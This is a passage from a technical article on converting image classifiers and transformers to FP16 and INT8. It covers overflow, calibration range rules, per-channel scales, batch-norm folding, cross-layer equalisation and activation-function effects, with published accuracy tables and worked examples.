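Overflow may also affect a network in one task but not another. In MMDeploy's benchmark, a Swin classifier lost no accuracy in FP16, but a Swin network that locates and outlines objects fell from 42.5 to 37.7 in box average precision, the standard score for detection. The benchmark includes a general warning that some networks score poorly in FP16 and need changes to avoid overflow, but it doesn't identify the cause of this drop.

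### Keeping sensitive operations in FP32

The usual remedy is to run the operations that overflow in FP32 and leave the rest in FP16. The clearest comparison of selective and blanket FP16 comes from a text classifier. Mukherjee and Cha (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference*, trained BERT, a transformer for text, to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, and tested it on 872 sentences:

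| BERT version | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 92.43 | – | – |
| FP16, with softmax and LayerNorm in FP32 | 92.43 | 0.00 | 0 |
| FP16 throughout | 92.09 | 0.34 | 3 |

The three changed sentences were nearly ties. In each case, the correct label had a probability of about 0.51 in FP32 and just under 0.50 in blanket FP16. Three changes are too few to prove a loss of accuracy, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The output errors are stronger evidence. The largest error against FP32 was 0.041 with blanket FP16 and 0.002 with the selective version.

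Mukherjee and Cha also tested GPT-2, a transformer that generates text. Converting the whole model to FP16 produced NaNs in 0.3% of runs on random input and 1.8% on passages from Wikipedia, while the selective version, which kept softmax and LayerNorm in FP32, produced none. They attribute the NaNs to overflow in softmax. The scores entering softmax reached 248, which FP16 can represent, so the overflow would have to come from the exponentials or a later step. Keeping the two operations in FP32 reduced the speedup by only about 7%, because they took just 14% of the running time.

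For networks with very large activations, this may not be enough, because the activations also pass through layers that are still in FP16. Nishikawa split DINOv2-L into five parts and kept only the last in FP32. Across the 14 image sizes, the average accuracy of this mixed version was between 0.00 and 0.17 points below FP32. At 32 pixels, the smallest size reported for both the mixed and FP16 versions, the mixed version took 8.7 milliseconds, only slightly longer than the broken FP16 version. Nishikawa also rebuilt each of DINOv3-L's four parts in FP16 in turn, but each time the output stopped depending on the image, so the whole network had to stay in FP32.

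BF16 is an alternative 16-bit format on chips that support it, though Nvidia's Turing GPUs don't. It has the same 8 exponent bits as FP32, so a value of 356,409 doesn't overflow. But it has only 7 fraction bits and rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16, so more predictions change on images with thin margins.

### Checks before accepting the conversion

The first check is to run several very different images through the FP16 version and confirm that the logits are finite and differ between images, which takes a few seconds. The images should be real photographs, because the GPT-2 test produced six times as many NaNs on real text as on random input.

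Next, the engineer should run the FP32 model on a few hundred images and record the largest absolute activation inside each layer, including intermediate sums where the software exposes them. A large block's output can be small even when a value inside the block would overflow in FP16. Any operation that produces a value near or above 65,504 should stay in FP32. If the activations look safe but accuracy is still poor, switching parts of the network back to FP32 one at a time will narrow down the cause.

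The build also needs checking. TensorRT chooses its low-level routines by timing them, and Nishikawa found that the same part could be in FP16 in one build and FP32 in another. An FP32 part is about twice as large, so a supposedly FP16 file that is nearly as large as the FP32 one probably contains parts still in FP32.

Finally, the paired comparison on the full validation set gives the accuracy gap. For a convolutional classifier, a gap above about 0.1 points is unusual enough to justify rechecking the preprocessing and the build. For a transformer, the engineer should repeat the comparison whenever the weights, input size or TensorRT version changes, since a good FP16 result for one combination may not hold for another.

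## Converting a classifier to INT8, step by step

Each FP16 number has its own exponent, so the format adapts to large and small values. INT8 has no exponent, so each array of weights or activations needs its own range for the 256 integers to cover. In static post-training quantisation, the standard method, the converter fixes every range before deployment. Dynamic quantisation instead recomputes the activation ranges for each input. According to *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021), this takes so much computation that practitioners mostly use static ranges.

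### Folding batch normalisation into the convolutions

For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by the square root of a variance σ² plus a tiny constant ε, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. Folding it into a convolution with weights w and bias b gives a single convolution with

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β + γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The folded network is still in floating point and should give the same outputs as before, so this step is easy to check. Torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, merges the following ReLU into the same operation. If the lowest integer represents zero, clipping negative results to that integer has the same effect as ReLU.

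The converter must choose the weight scales after folding, because the chip will use the folded weights. Wu and colleagues converted only the weights of EfficientNet-B0 to INT8, with one scale per layer. Accuracy was 76.85% in FP32, 76.68% in INT8 with batch normalisation left separate, and 12.93% in INT8 after folding. Folding can make some channels' weights much larger than others', because each channel has its own γ and σ. A test that leaves batch normalisation separate would miss this loss. *HAWQV3* (2020) lists several earlier methods that kept batch normalisation in FP32, which an integer-only chip cannot run.

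### Symmetric and asymmetric mappings

For real values between r_min and r_max, the asymmetric mapping uses a scale S and a zero point Z:

S = (r_max − r_min) / 255

Z = −128 − round(r_min / S)

quantise: q = clip(round(r / S) + Z, −128, 127)

dequantise: r̂ = S × (q − Z)

Here q is the stored integer, r̂ is the real number it stands for, and clip replaces anything outside the limits with the nearest limit. Wu and colleagues define the scale as 1/S, so their formulas multiply by the scale where these divide by it. The range must include zero, and because Z is a whole number, zero is stored without rounding error. This matters because ReLU outputs many zeros and convolutions often pad the edges of an image with them.

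The symmetric mapping sets Z to 0 and S to the largest absolute value divided by 127. If the values are never negative, this leaves about half the integers unused. For a layer whose activations lie between 0 and 6, the asymmetric step is 6/255, or 0.0235, so 0.50 is 21.25 steps, which rounds to 21. INT8 stores this as 21 − 128 = −107, which represents 0.494. The symmetric step is 6/127, or 0.0472, so 0.50 becomes 0.520.

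Asymmetric weights are slower, though. A layer adds up products of the form (q_w − Z_w)(q_x − Z_x), where w marks weights and x marks activations. Over n products, the sum is

Σ q_w q_x − Z_x Σ q_w − Z_w Σ q_x + n Z_w Z_x

The converter can work out Σ q_w and n Z_w Z_x in advance because the weights are fixed. But Σ q_x changes with every image, so the chip must compute it each time unless Z_w is zero. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends symmetric weights and asymmetric activations. Wu and colleagues found symmetric mappings sufficient for both at 8 bits.

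### One weight scale per layer or one per channel

Per-tensor quantisation gives all the filters in a layer the same scale. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a filter whose weights never exceed 0.02 in magnitude can use only five integer values. Per-channel quantisation gives each filter its own scale, so the small filter gets a step of about 0.00016. In Wu and colleagues' weight-only test, per-channel scales kept the folded EfficientNet-B0 at 76.72%. ResNet-50 gained less, rising from 75.84% with per-tensor scales to 76.14%. Depthwise convolutions benefit most, because their weight ranges vary widely between channels.

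Activations normally keep one scale per tensor because an ordinary convolution adds products from all the input channels, and the chip can add them as integers only if they share a scale. Weights can have a separate scale for each output channel, because each output channel uses just one filter. Some chips still support only one scale per weight tensor, so the choice depends on the target chip.

Setting the range of the weights is simple at 8 bits. Wu and colleagues set each channel's range from its largest absolute weight, and none of their ten classifiers lost more than 0.4% of its FP32 accuracy when they converted only the weights to INT8.

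### Rounding error against clipping error

Activations are harder to quantise because they vary from image to image and can include rare, very large values. Suppose one activation in the layer above reaches 60. Extending the range to 60 makes the step ten times larger, at 0.235. A value of 0.50 is then 2.1 steps, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.471. The error on this value grows from 0.006 to 0.029, and every activation below 0.118 becomes zero. If the converter keeps the range at 6 instead, 0.50 still becomes 0.494, but the outlier is clipped from 60 to 6.

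The better choice depends partly on how common outliers are. Rounding errors spread roughly evenly across one step, so their average square is S²/12, which is 0.000046 for the narrow range and 0.0046 for the wide one. Clipping 60 to 6 adds a squared error of 54², or 2,916. The two ranges therefore have the same average squared error when about one activation in 640,000 is an outlier. The first stage of ResNet-50 outputs about 800,000 values per image, so one outlier per image would make the two errors nearly equal. A range somewhere between 6 and 60 would usually have a smaller squared error than either.

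Squared error is only a proxy for accuracy. An outlier may have little influence on the predicted class, while a coarse quantisation step affects the whole layer.

### Choosing the activation range

After recording the activations for the calibration images, the converter applies a rule to choose the range. The usual rules are:

- **Minimum-maximum** covers everything seen, so it clips none of the calibration values.
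- **Percentile** clips a fixed share of the largest values. A 99.99% range clips one in 10,000.
- **Entropy** builds a histogram of the activations, tries many cut-offs and keeps the one whose quantised histogram is closest to the original. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
- **Mean squared error** picks the range with the smallest average squared difference between the original and dequantised values.
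- **Moving average** updates the range after each batch, giving the new batch a small weight.

Wu and colleagues compared the first three on ImageNet, with per-channel INT8 weights. Subtracting some of their INT8 accuracies from the FP32 ones gives these accuracy gaps in percentage points, where "Max" is the symmetric form of minimum-maximum:

| Network | FP32 accuracy (%) | Max | Entropy | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.9999% |
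|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Inception v3 | 77.34 | 4.81 | −0.20 | 1.13 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Inception v4 | 79.71 | 79.59 | 0.11 | 1.55 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 8.52 |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.88 | 2.47 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.85 | 54.55 | 4.79 | 5.98 | 8.52 | 24.97 | 34.36 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.61 | 27.34 | 4.65 | 3.81 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 4.48 |

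Inception v4, a large convolutional network, shows the effect of outliers most clearly. With the full range, its accuracy was 0.12%, about the same as random guessing. Clipping one activation in a million raised accuracy to 71.19%, and clipping one in 10,000 brought it within 0.08 points of the unquantised model. Clipping one in 1,000 was too much for most of the networks, including ResNet-50.

No rule was best for every network. ResNet-50's accuracy barely depends on the choice, and the 0.07-point difference between entropy and 99.99% is only 35 images. The choice matters much more for EfficientNet-B0, but even the best rule leaves a gap of 4.8 points. Wu and colleagues recommend trying several rules and keeping the best. They compared the rules on the same validation images they used to report accuracy, which slightly inflates the best rule's result.

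Nagel and colleagues later tested setting the activation ranges by mean squared error, with the activations quantised and the weights in FP32. At 8 bits, MobileNetV2 scored 71.35% with this rule, against 70.96% with minimum-maximum and 71.72% in FP32. On ResNet-18 the two rules differed by 0.01 points. The choice mattered far more at 4 bits, where ResNet-18 scored 31.40% with mean squared error and 18.82% with minimum-maximum. In the last layer, mean squared error counts hundreds of unimportant low logits as heavily as the few high ones that decide the class, so Nagel and colleagues chose that layer's range by how well it preserved the softmax probabilities. That raised ResNet-18's 4-bit accuracy to 59.07% but changed its 8-bit accuracy by only 0.01 points.

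The moving average comes from quantisation-aware training, where Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, used it to smooth activation ranges over thousands of training steps. Some converters also use it for calibration. If the range is 6 and the next batch reaches 60, a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 rises to 11.4. It falls back to about 6.7 after twenty more batches that reach 6. The final range therefore depends on the order of the images.

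Shin converted the convolutional part of DETR, a network that locates objects, with two toolchains and got very different results. ONNX Runtime, with minimum-maximum ranges from 100 images, cut the detection score from 0.421 to 0.265. A compiler from the chip maker DEEPX, which uses a moving average, left it almost unchanged (0.438 and 0.439). Shin attributes the difference to the calibration rule, but the ONNX Runtime calibration also used images of varying size while DEEPX's used a fixed size, so the rule may not explain all of it.

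The hardware can also affect the choice. Entropy is TensorRT's default rule, but *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) found it unreliable for INT8 on the DLA, a fixed-function accelerator in some Nvidia chips. A 99.99% range worked best there, apparently because the clipped values were brief spikes that carried no information about the class. The network had also been through quantisation-aware training, so the result may not apply to plain conversion. None of these rules handles the uneven outputs of attention in vision transformers well, so researchers have designed special quantisers for them.

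### How many calibration images, and which

A few hundred images are usually enough for setting 8-bit ranges. Wu and colleagues used 1,024 for each classifier, and Nagel and colleagues suggest 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (2023) repeated the conversion of RegNetX-600M, a small convolutional classifier, 50 times for each calibration size. With 6-bit weights and activations, accuracy was 72.7% with a standard deviation of 0.44 points for one image, and 73.0% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points for 32 images. Using 1,024 images gave almost no further improvement. At 8 bits the steps are a quarter as large, so the result should depend even less on the sample. Accuracy on individual classes was less stable, and for the two classes reported it still varied by about a point between runs with 1,024 images.

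Methods that adjust the weights as well as the ranges need more data. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) found that accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 images for a vision transformer with 4-bit weights and activations. Nagel and colleagues set activation ranges without any images, using the means and standard deviations stored in batch normalisation. With 8-bit activations, MobileNetV2 scored 71.32% this way, 0.03 points below the result when mean squared error was used to set the ranges.

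More calibration images don't always help. A minimum-maximum range can only widen as the sample grows, and a larger sample is more likely to include an outlier that increases the quantisation step.

Calibration images should go through the same preprocessing as images in deployment. If the deployed network receives normalised pixels but calibration uses raw values from 0 to 255, the ranges will be wrong from the first layer on. The calibration images should also be a random sample. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the first 500 files in a folder sorted by class would all come from one class.

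*Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) compared calibration on ImageNet's training images, its test images, unusual photographs, handwritten digits and white noise. The choice of data had little effect on the paper's methods, which learn how to round each weight. Calibrating on the test images gave a marginal gain because the methods fitted those particular images. This robustness may not carry over to range setting, where one unusual image can set the maximum.

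### Multiplying in 8 bits, adding in 32

With symmetric weights, an integer layer computes each output as

q_y = clip(Z_y + round(M × (Σ q_w (q_x − Z_x) + q_b)), −128, 127)

M = S_w S_x / S_y

where y marks the output and q_b is the bias, stored as a 32-bit integer with scale S_w S_x. The bias has higher precision because the layer adds it to many outputs, so any error in it would shift all of them the same way.

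Take three weights, 0.50, −0.25 and 0.635, with a step of 0.005. Their integers are 100, −50 and 127. The activations are 0.50, 2.00 and 4.00 in the range 0 to 6, so q_x − Z_x is 21, 85 and 170. The sum is

100 × 21 − 50 × 85 + 127 × 170 = 19,440

Each unit of the sum represents 0.005 × 0.0235, so the sum represents 2.287. The exact answer is 2.290, and the difference comes from storing 0.50 as 0.494. If the layer's output range is 0 to 12, S_y is 0.0471 and M is 0.0025. Rescaling the sum by M gives 48.6, which rounds to 49 and represents 2.306. Here, rounding the output added more error than rounding the inputs.

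The sum needs 32 bits because a single product can reach about 32,000, close to the maximum of a signed 16-bit integer. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of at least 66,000 such products, far more than the 4,608 that a 3 × 3 filter with 512 input channels adds for each output value.

M is usually not a whole number, so an integer-only chip needs a way to multiply by it. Jacob and colleagues write M as a number between 0.5 and 1, divided by a power of two. In this example, M is 0.64 / 2^8. The chip multiplies by 0.64 in high-precision integer form and then shifts the result 8 bits to the right. Other routines multiply by M in floating point, which adds little computation because it happens only once for hundreds or thousands of products.

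Jacob and colleagues warn about an ARM instruction for this step that rounds −1.5 up to −1 rather than away from zero to −2. This small upward bias, repeated across a network, caused a significant loss of accuracy. Integer kernels with the same inputs and scales compute the same exact 32-bit sum, but they can rescale and round it differently, so the same INT8 file can give different predictions on different chips.

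Operations between the convolutions also add rounding. ResNet's shortcut connections add two arrays with different scales, so the chip must convert them to a common scale before adding them and then rescale the sum. Average pooling also rounds, because the average of several integers may not be an integer. Max pooling adds no rounding, since it only picks one of its inputs.

### Simulated INT8 and real INT8

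Many published INT8 accuracies come from simulation, also called fake quantisation. The software rounds each weight and activation to the INT8 grid, converts it back to a real number and does the layer's arithmetic in floating point. This lets researchers test many settings on an ordinary GPU without writing integer kernels.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) explains that simulated and integer arithmetic use the same rounded numbers but apply the scales at different points. Integer arithmetic multiplies whole numbers and then rescales the total, while simulation applies the scales before multiplying. The results would be equal in exact arithmetic, so simulation adds only a floating-point rounding error, which is much smaller than the quantisation error.

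OpenVINO's *Post-Training Quantization of PyTorch models with NNCF* compares FP32, simulated INT8 and real INT8 versions of a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. Accuracy was 60.74% for FP32, 60.66% for simulated INT8 and 60.62% for real INT8. The 0.04-point difference between the two INT8 versions is four images out of 10,000. The simulation took nearly twice as long as FP32 in PyTorch, because it adds rounding steps without using integer arithmetic. The real INT8 version processed about four times as many images per second as FP32.

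Simulated accuracy closely matches the chip's only if the simulation includes every rounding step that the chip performs. Simulations can miss additions, pooling or the folding of batch normalisation, and they often miss steps around Swish, the smooth activation function in EfficientNet. Nagel and colleagues note that a chip without dedicated support for such functions must round both before and after them, which can greatly reduce accuracy. A simulation that rounds only once would overestimate the chip's accuracy.

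### When only some layers are integer

"INT8" can also describe networks with very different amounts of integer arithmetic. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) describes weight-only quantisation, which shrinks the file but leaves the computation in floating point. Wu and colleagues' results for EfficientNet-B0 show how much the definition matters:

| What is in INT8 | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
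|---|---|
| Nothing (FP32) | 76.85 |
| Weights only | 76.72 |
| Weights and activations in 72 of 82 layers | 76.35 |
| Weights and activations in all 82 layers | 72.06 |

All three reduced-precision versions could appear in a table as "INT8".

Transformers often stay partly in floating point. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small mixed-precision vision transformer with 16 integer matrix multiplications and four attention multiplications in FP32. In Shin's test of DETR, the DEEPX compiler automatically left most of the transformer in FP32 on the CPU, which protected accuracy but took 88% of the running time. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) warns that real speedups depend on whether nonlinear operations fall back to floating point.

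The engineer can inspect the converted file to see which operations are integer, but the runtime may still change them. TensorRT 10 discourages its older implicit mode, in which TensorRT decided where to use INT8, in favour of files with explicit quantise and dequantise steps. These steps show where INT8 is meant to be used, and a per-layer profile on the device shows what ran.

Before comparing a published INT8 accuracy with another result, an engineer should ask:

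- Which layers have both weights and activations in INT8, and which stay in floating point?
- Did an integer kernel produce the figure, and on which chip, or did a simulation?
- Do the weights have one scale per layer or one per channel?
- Which rule set the activation ranges, with how many images, and did anyone choose that rule on the test images?
- What did the same weights score in FP32 with the same preprocessing?

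Wu and colleagues answer nearly all of these questions. Their figures come from a PyTorch simulation with per-channel weights and 1,024 training images. The simulation rounds the inputs of convolutions and matrix multiplications but leaves most other operations in floating point. An integer-only chip also has to round those other operations, so its accuracy gap could be larger than the one in their table.

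## Convolutional classifiers: measured INT8 gaps and their causes

ResNets usually lose a few tenths of a percentage point of top-1 accuracy when quantised to INT8, while MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet often lose several points. RepVGG, a network that merges parallel branches into a single convolution after training, can lose nearly all its accuracy. Most of the difference comes from the ranges of the weights and activations. Some designers have changed their networks to make those ranges easier to quantise.

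### Gaps by family

The table below compares accuracy gaps from three suppliers of converted networks. According to the *Image classification reference training scripts*, most of PyTorch's ready-made INT8 weights come from post-training quantisation with 32 batches of 32 calibration images. They are made for a CPU back end that by default uses a separate scale for each weight channel. NVIDIA's *Model Zoo Results* gives figures for TensorRT 8.4 on an A100, a data-centre GPU. DEEPX's *DX Model Zoo* compares FP32 accuracy with accuracy on the company's own chip but does not list the calibration settings.

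| Design | Network | PyTorch, CPU | TensorRT, A100 | DEEPX chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | SqueezeNet 1.1 | – | – | 0.09 |
| | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | – | – | 0.13 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | – | 0.09 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.21 or 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| | ResNet-101 | – | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| | GoogLeNet | −0.05 | – | – |
| | Inception v3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| | DenseNet-121 | – | – | 0.90 |
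| Grouped convolutions | ResNeXt-101 32×8d | 0.33 or 0.26 | – | – |
| | RegNetX-800MF | – | – | 0.33 |
| | RegNetY-800MF | – | – | 0.30 |
| Depthwise, ReLU or ReLU6 | MobileNetV1 | – | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.22 (QAT) | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| | ShuffleNetV2 1.0× | 1.00 | – | – |
| Depthwise, Swish or hard-swish | MobileNetV3-Large | 1.04 (QAT) | – | 3.90 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | – | 5.26 | – |
| | EfficientNet-B2 | – | – | 1.37 |
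| | EfficientNet-B3 | – | 2.48 | – |
| | EfficientNetV2-S | – | – | 4.83 |
| Merged branches | RepVGG-A1 | – | – | 65.56 |

Where PyTorch has two figures, they are for its older and newer weights. Each filter in a grouped convolution uses only some of the input channels, so grouped convolutions lie between ordinary and depthwise ones.

PyTorch's two MobileNet figures come from networks trained further with the rounding simulated (quantisation-aware training, or QAT), but its main table lists them, unmarked, beside networks converted without further training. NVIDIA tried both methods on MobileNetV2 and found a gap of 0.90 points after plain conversion and 0.15 after QAT. PyTorch's 0.22-point gap for MobileNetV2 is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy lost by converting it without retraining.

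Differences of a tenth or two of a percentage point between the columns mean little, as with other published gaps. GoogLeNet's gain is 24 images out of 50,000, which could easily be chance. The larger differences between designs are more informative, and the number of weights doesn't explain them. SqueezeNet 1.1 has 1.2 million weights and loses 0.09 points on DEEPX's chip, while EfficientNetV2-S has 21 million and loses 4.83.

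DenseNet-121 is the exception among the ordinary convolutional networks. It joins the outputs of many earlier layers into one array, and a chip that needs a single scale for the joined array would coarsely round the outputs with small ranges. That might explain the loss, but the network lost only about 0.3 points in OpenVINO, so DEEPX's conversion probably contributed.

ResNets can also do worse than the table suggests if the activation ranges are poorly chosen. In the 2018 simulations of *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, ResNet-v2-152's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.0%, and quantising the activations alone caused the same loss. *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for the range that minimised each layer's quantisation error and found almost no 8-bit loss on ResNets and Inception v3.

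ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional family that borrows several features from transformers. PyTorch publishes four sizes in FP32, with accuracies from 82.52% to 84.41%, but no INT8 versions. ConvNeXt uses 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions, LayerNorm and GELU, so it may lose more accuracy in INT8 than a ResNet does.

### Depthwise convolutions and unequal weight ranges

Weight ranges vary widely between the filters of a depthwise layer, and a shared scale can round all the weights in the smallest filters to zero. Suppose one filter's weights lie within ±0.02 and another's within ±10. With a shared scale, the step is 10/127, or about 0.079. The largest weight in the small filter is about a quarter of a step, so all its weights round to zero, and the channel outputs the same value for every image.

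A filter with small weights may still matter to the prediction, because its input may be large or the next layer may multiply its output by large weights. If such a filter rounds to zero in an ordinary convolution, the other filters use the same input channels, so some of the channels' information still gets through. A depthwise layer has only one filter per input channel, so if that filter rounds to zero, the channel's information is lost.

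Folding batch normalisation into the weights is a major source of unequal ranges, because it multiplies each filter by γ / √(σ² + ε). In *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) traced the collapse in MobileNetV1's accuracy to channels that output only zeros. These channels have a variance σ² of zero, so their multiplier is γ / √ε, or about 32γ with TensorFlow's ε of 0.001. A channel with a variance of 1 has a multiplier of roughly γ. In the first depthwise layer, 6 of the 32 channels had outlying multipliers, which set the quantisation step for the other channels even though these 6 carried no information about the image.

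MobileNetV1 scored 70.50% in FP32 and 1.80% in INT8. Without retraining, Sheng and colleagues replaced the zero variances with the average variance of the layer's other channels, which raised INT8 accuracy to 45.73%. That supports their explanation, although INT8 still trailed FP32 by about 25 points.

The 2018 simulations in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* show how much a separate scale for each channel helps. These are top-1 accuracies with both weights and activations in INT8:

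| Network | FP32 (%) | One scale per layer, asymmetric (%) | One scale per channel, symmetric (%) | One scale per channel, asymmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.9 | 0.1 | 59.1 | 70.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 0.1 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 74.0 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-v1-50 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Both MobileNets dropped to the level of random guessing with one scale per layer, while ResNet-v1-50 and Inception v3 barely changed. MobileNetV1 was also 11 points more accurate with asymmetric weights than with symmetric ones. This may be because the nine weights in a depthwise filter can nearly all have the same sign, which would leave about half of the integers unused in a symmetric mapping.

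### Cross-layer equalisation and bias correction

In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) recovered most of MobileNetV2's accuracy without per-channel scales, images or retraining.

Their first step, cross-layer equalisation, depends on a property of ReLU. For any positive number s, ReLU(sx) = s × ReLU(x). A converter can therefore divide a filter's weights and bias by s and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by s, and the FP32 network will give the same output as before. The best choice is

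s = √(r₁ / r₂)

where r₁ is the largest absolute weight in the filter and r₂ is the largest absolute weight that the next layer applies to its output. This makes the two ranges equal.

The two filters in the earlier example have r₁ values of 0.02 and 10. Suppose the next layer's weights for them reach 2 and 0.1, respectively. For the small filter, s is √(0.02/2), or 0.1, so its range grows to 0.2 and the next layer's shrinks to 0.2. For the large filter, s is √(10/0.1), or 10, and both ranges become 1. The shared step in the depthwise layer falls from 0.079 to 0.0079. The small filter's weights, which all rounded to zero before, now span about 25 steps on each side of zero.

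MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6, which clips values above 6. After equalisation, each channel would need a different cut-off, so Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues replaced ReLU6 with ReLU. This lowered FP32 accuracy by only 0.02 points.

Equalisation divides the bias by s, which enlarges the bias where s is below 1 and can widen the activation range. The second step therefore moves part of a large bias into the next layer. If a channel's values before ReLU almost always exceed some positive number c, subtracting c before ReLU and adding its effect back in the next layer changes almost nothing. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues set c to three standard deviations below the mean, using the constants stored in batch normalisation. If the values follow a normal distribution, about one in 700 lies below c.

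Bias correction deals with rounding errors that shift a channel's average output. Suppose the errors in a depthwise filter's nine weights add up to 0.01 and the input channel averages 3. The output is then 0.03 too high on average, and the shift carries into the next layer. Such errors mostly cancel in a filter with thousands of weights, but often don't in one with only nine. Bias correction estimates the average shift and subtracts it from the bias. It needs no images, because it can calculate the average input from the preceding batch normalisation and the activation function.

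The results for MobileNetV2, with one asymmetric scale per tensor except in the last row, were:

| Version | FP32 (%) | INT8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72 | 0.12 |
| Bias correction alone | 71.72 | 52.02 |
| ReLU in place of ReLU6 | 71.70 | 0.11 |
| ReLU and equalisation | 71.70 | 69.91 |
| ReLU, equalisation and moved biases | 71.57 | 70.92 |
| All of these plus bias correction | 71.57 | 71.19 |
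| Original with one scale per channel | 71.72 | 70.65 |

Equalisation accounts for most of the recovery. The full method is 0.53 points below the original FP32 network and does slightly better than per-channel scales. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues also tried a much cruder fix, clipping all the folded weights to ±15. INT8 accuracy was 2.55% with clipping alone and 70.43% with clipping and bias correction.

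With the same method, MobileNetV1 scored 70.5% in INT8 against 70.8% in FP32, and ResNet-18 scored 69.7% in both. But cross-layer equalisation is exact only for piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, not for Swish or hard-swish, which EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 use.

### Swish and hard-swish

Swish is x × sigmoid(x). Hard-swish, x × ReLU6(x + 3) / 6, is an approximation that takes less computation. Both are close to zero for large negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. In between, Swish dips to a minimum of about −0.28 and hard-swish to −0.375.

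Swish's negative dip is hard to represent in INT8 when the activations also include large positive values. If a Swish layer's outputs run from −0.28 to 20, the step is about 0.08, so the whole negative part of the curve maps to three or four integers.

The input to Swish can be an even bigger problem on chips that round it separately. Its range must include large negative values, even though Swish turns nearly all of them into zero. Merging a ReLU into the convolution avoids this because the chip never stores the values that ReLU discards.

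*Higher accuracy on vision models with EfficientNet-Lite* (Liu, 2020) reports that top-1 accuracy fell from 75% to 46% when a team at Google converted EfficientNet for phones. The team found very wide ranges, including one tensor that ran from −168 to 204. Swish can't output −168, so the tensor was probably the output of a convolution, before any activation function. Its range gives an INT8 step of 1.46. If it were the input to a Swish layer, all inputs from −3 to 3, where the function curves most, would share only five integers. About 45% of the integers would represent negative numbers, most of which Swish would map to almost zero.

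The team replaced Swish with ReLU6, which limits each output to between 0 and 6, giving a step of 0.0235. The resulting EfficientNet-Lite0 scored 74.4% in INT8 and 75.1% in FP32, a gap of 0.7 points. This is good evidence that Swish and its wide ranges caused most of the loss, although the team also made other changes to EfficientNet, and Liu does not give separate results for each.

Removing Swish lowers the accuracy a network starts from before quantisation. PyTorch's EfficientNet-B0 scores 77.69% in FP32, about 2.6 points above the simplified EfficientNet-Lite0. After plain conversion with TensorRT, EfficientNet-B0 scored 71.71%, below Lite0's INT8 accuracy, but after QAT it scored 75.82%, above Lite0's. An engineer who can retrain may therefore do better with the original EfficientNet, if the chip runs it efficiently.

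A 2026 test on a small accelerator shows a similar divide between activation functions. Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026), in *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, ran the body of each network in INT8 on a Hailo-8L chip and trained a new FP32 classification layer on its outputs. They tried several ways of repairing the quantised body and listed the best result for each network. Subtracting the INT8 accuracy from that of the FP32 version on a Raspberry Pi CPU gives these gaps in points:

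| Network | Activation function | CIFAR-100 | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ReLU | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNet-Lite4 | ReLU6 | −1.75 | −0.71 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | hard-swish | 12.73 | 1.88 |

The MobileNetV3 loss on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect poor calibration. Piechocki and colleagues calibrated with ImageNet photographs, and the resulting activation ranges may not have suited CIFAR-100 images, which are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the gains for EfficientNet-Lite4 are uncertain. The new classification layer could learn to compensate for some of the INT8 errors, so a plain conversion might do worse.

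ReLU6 helps quantisation when activations would otherwise span a very wide range, as in EfficientNet, but ordinary ReLU can be better if they already stay within a moderate range. When Sheng and colleagues removed batch normalisation and ReLU6 after MobileNetV1's depthwise layers and retrained, INT8 accuracy rose to 61.50%. When they also replaced the remaining ReLU6 functions with ReLU, it rose to 67.80%. They suspect that clipping at 6 in the early layers led training to produce activation distributions that were harder to quantise. Penalising large depthwise weights during training brought the final version to 68.03% in INT8 and 70.77% in FP32.

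### Squeeze-and-excitation blocks

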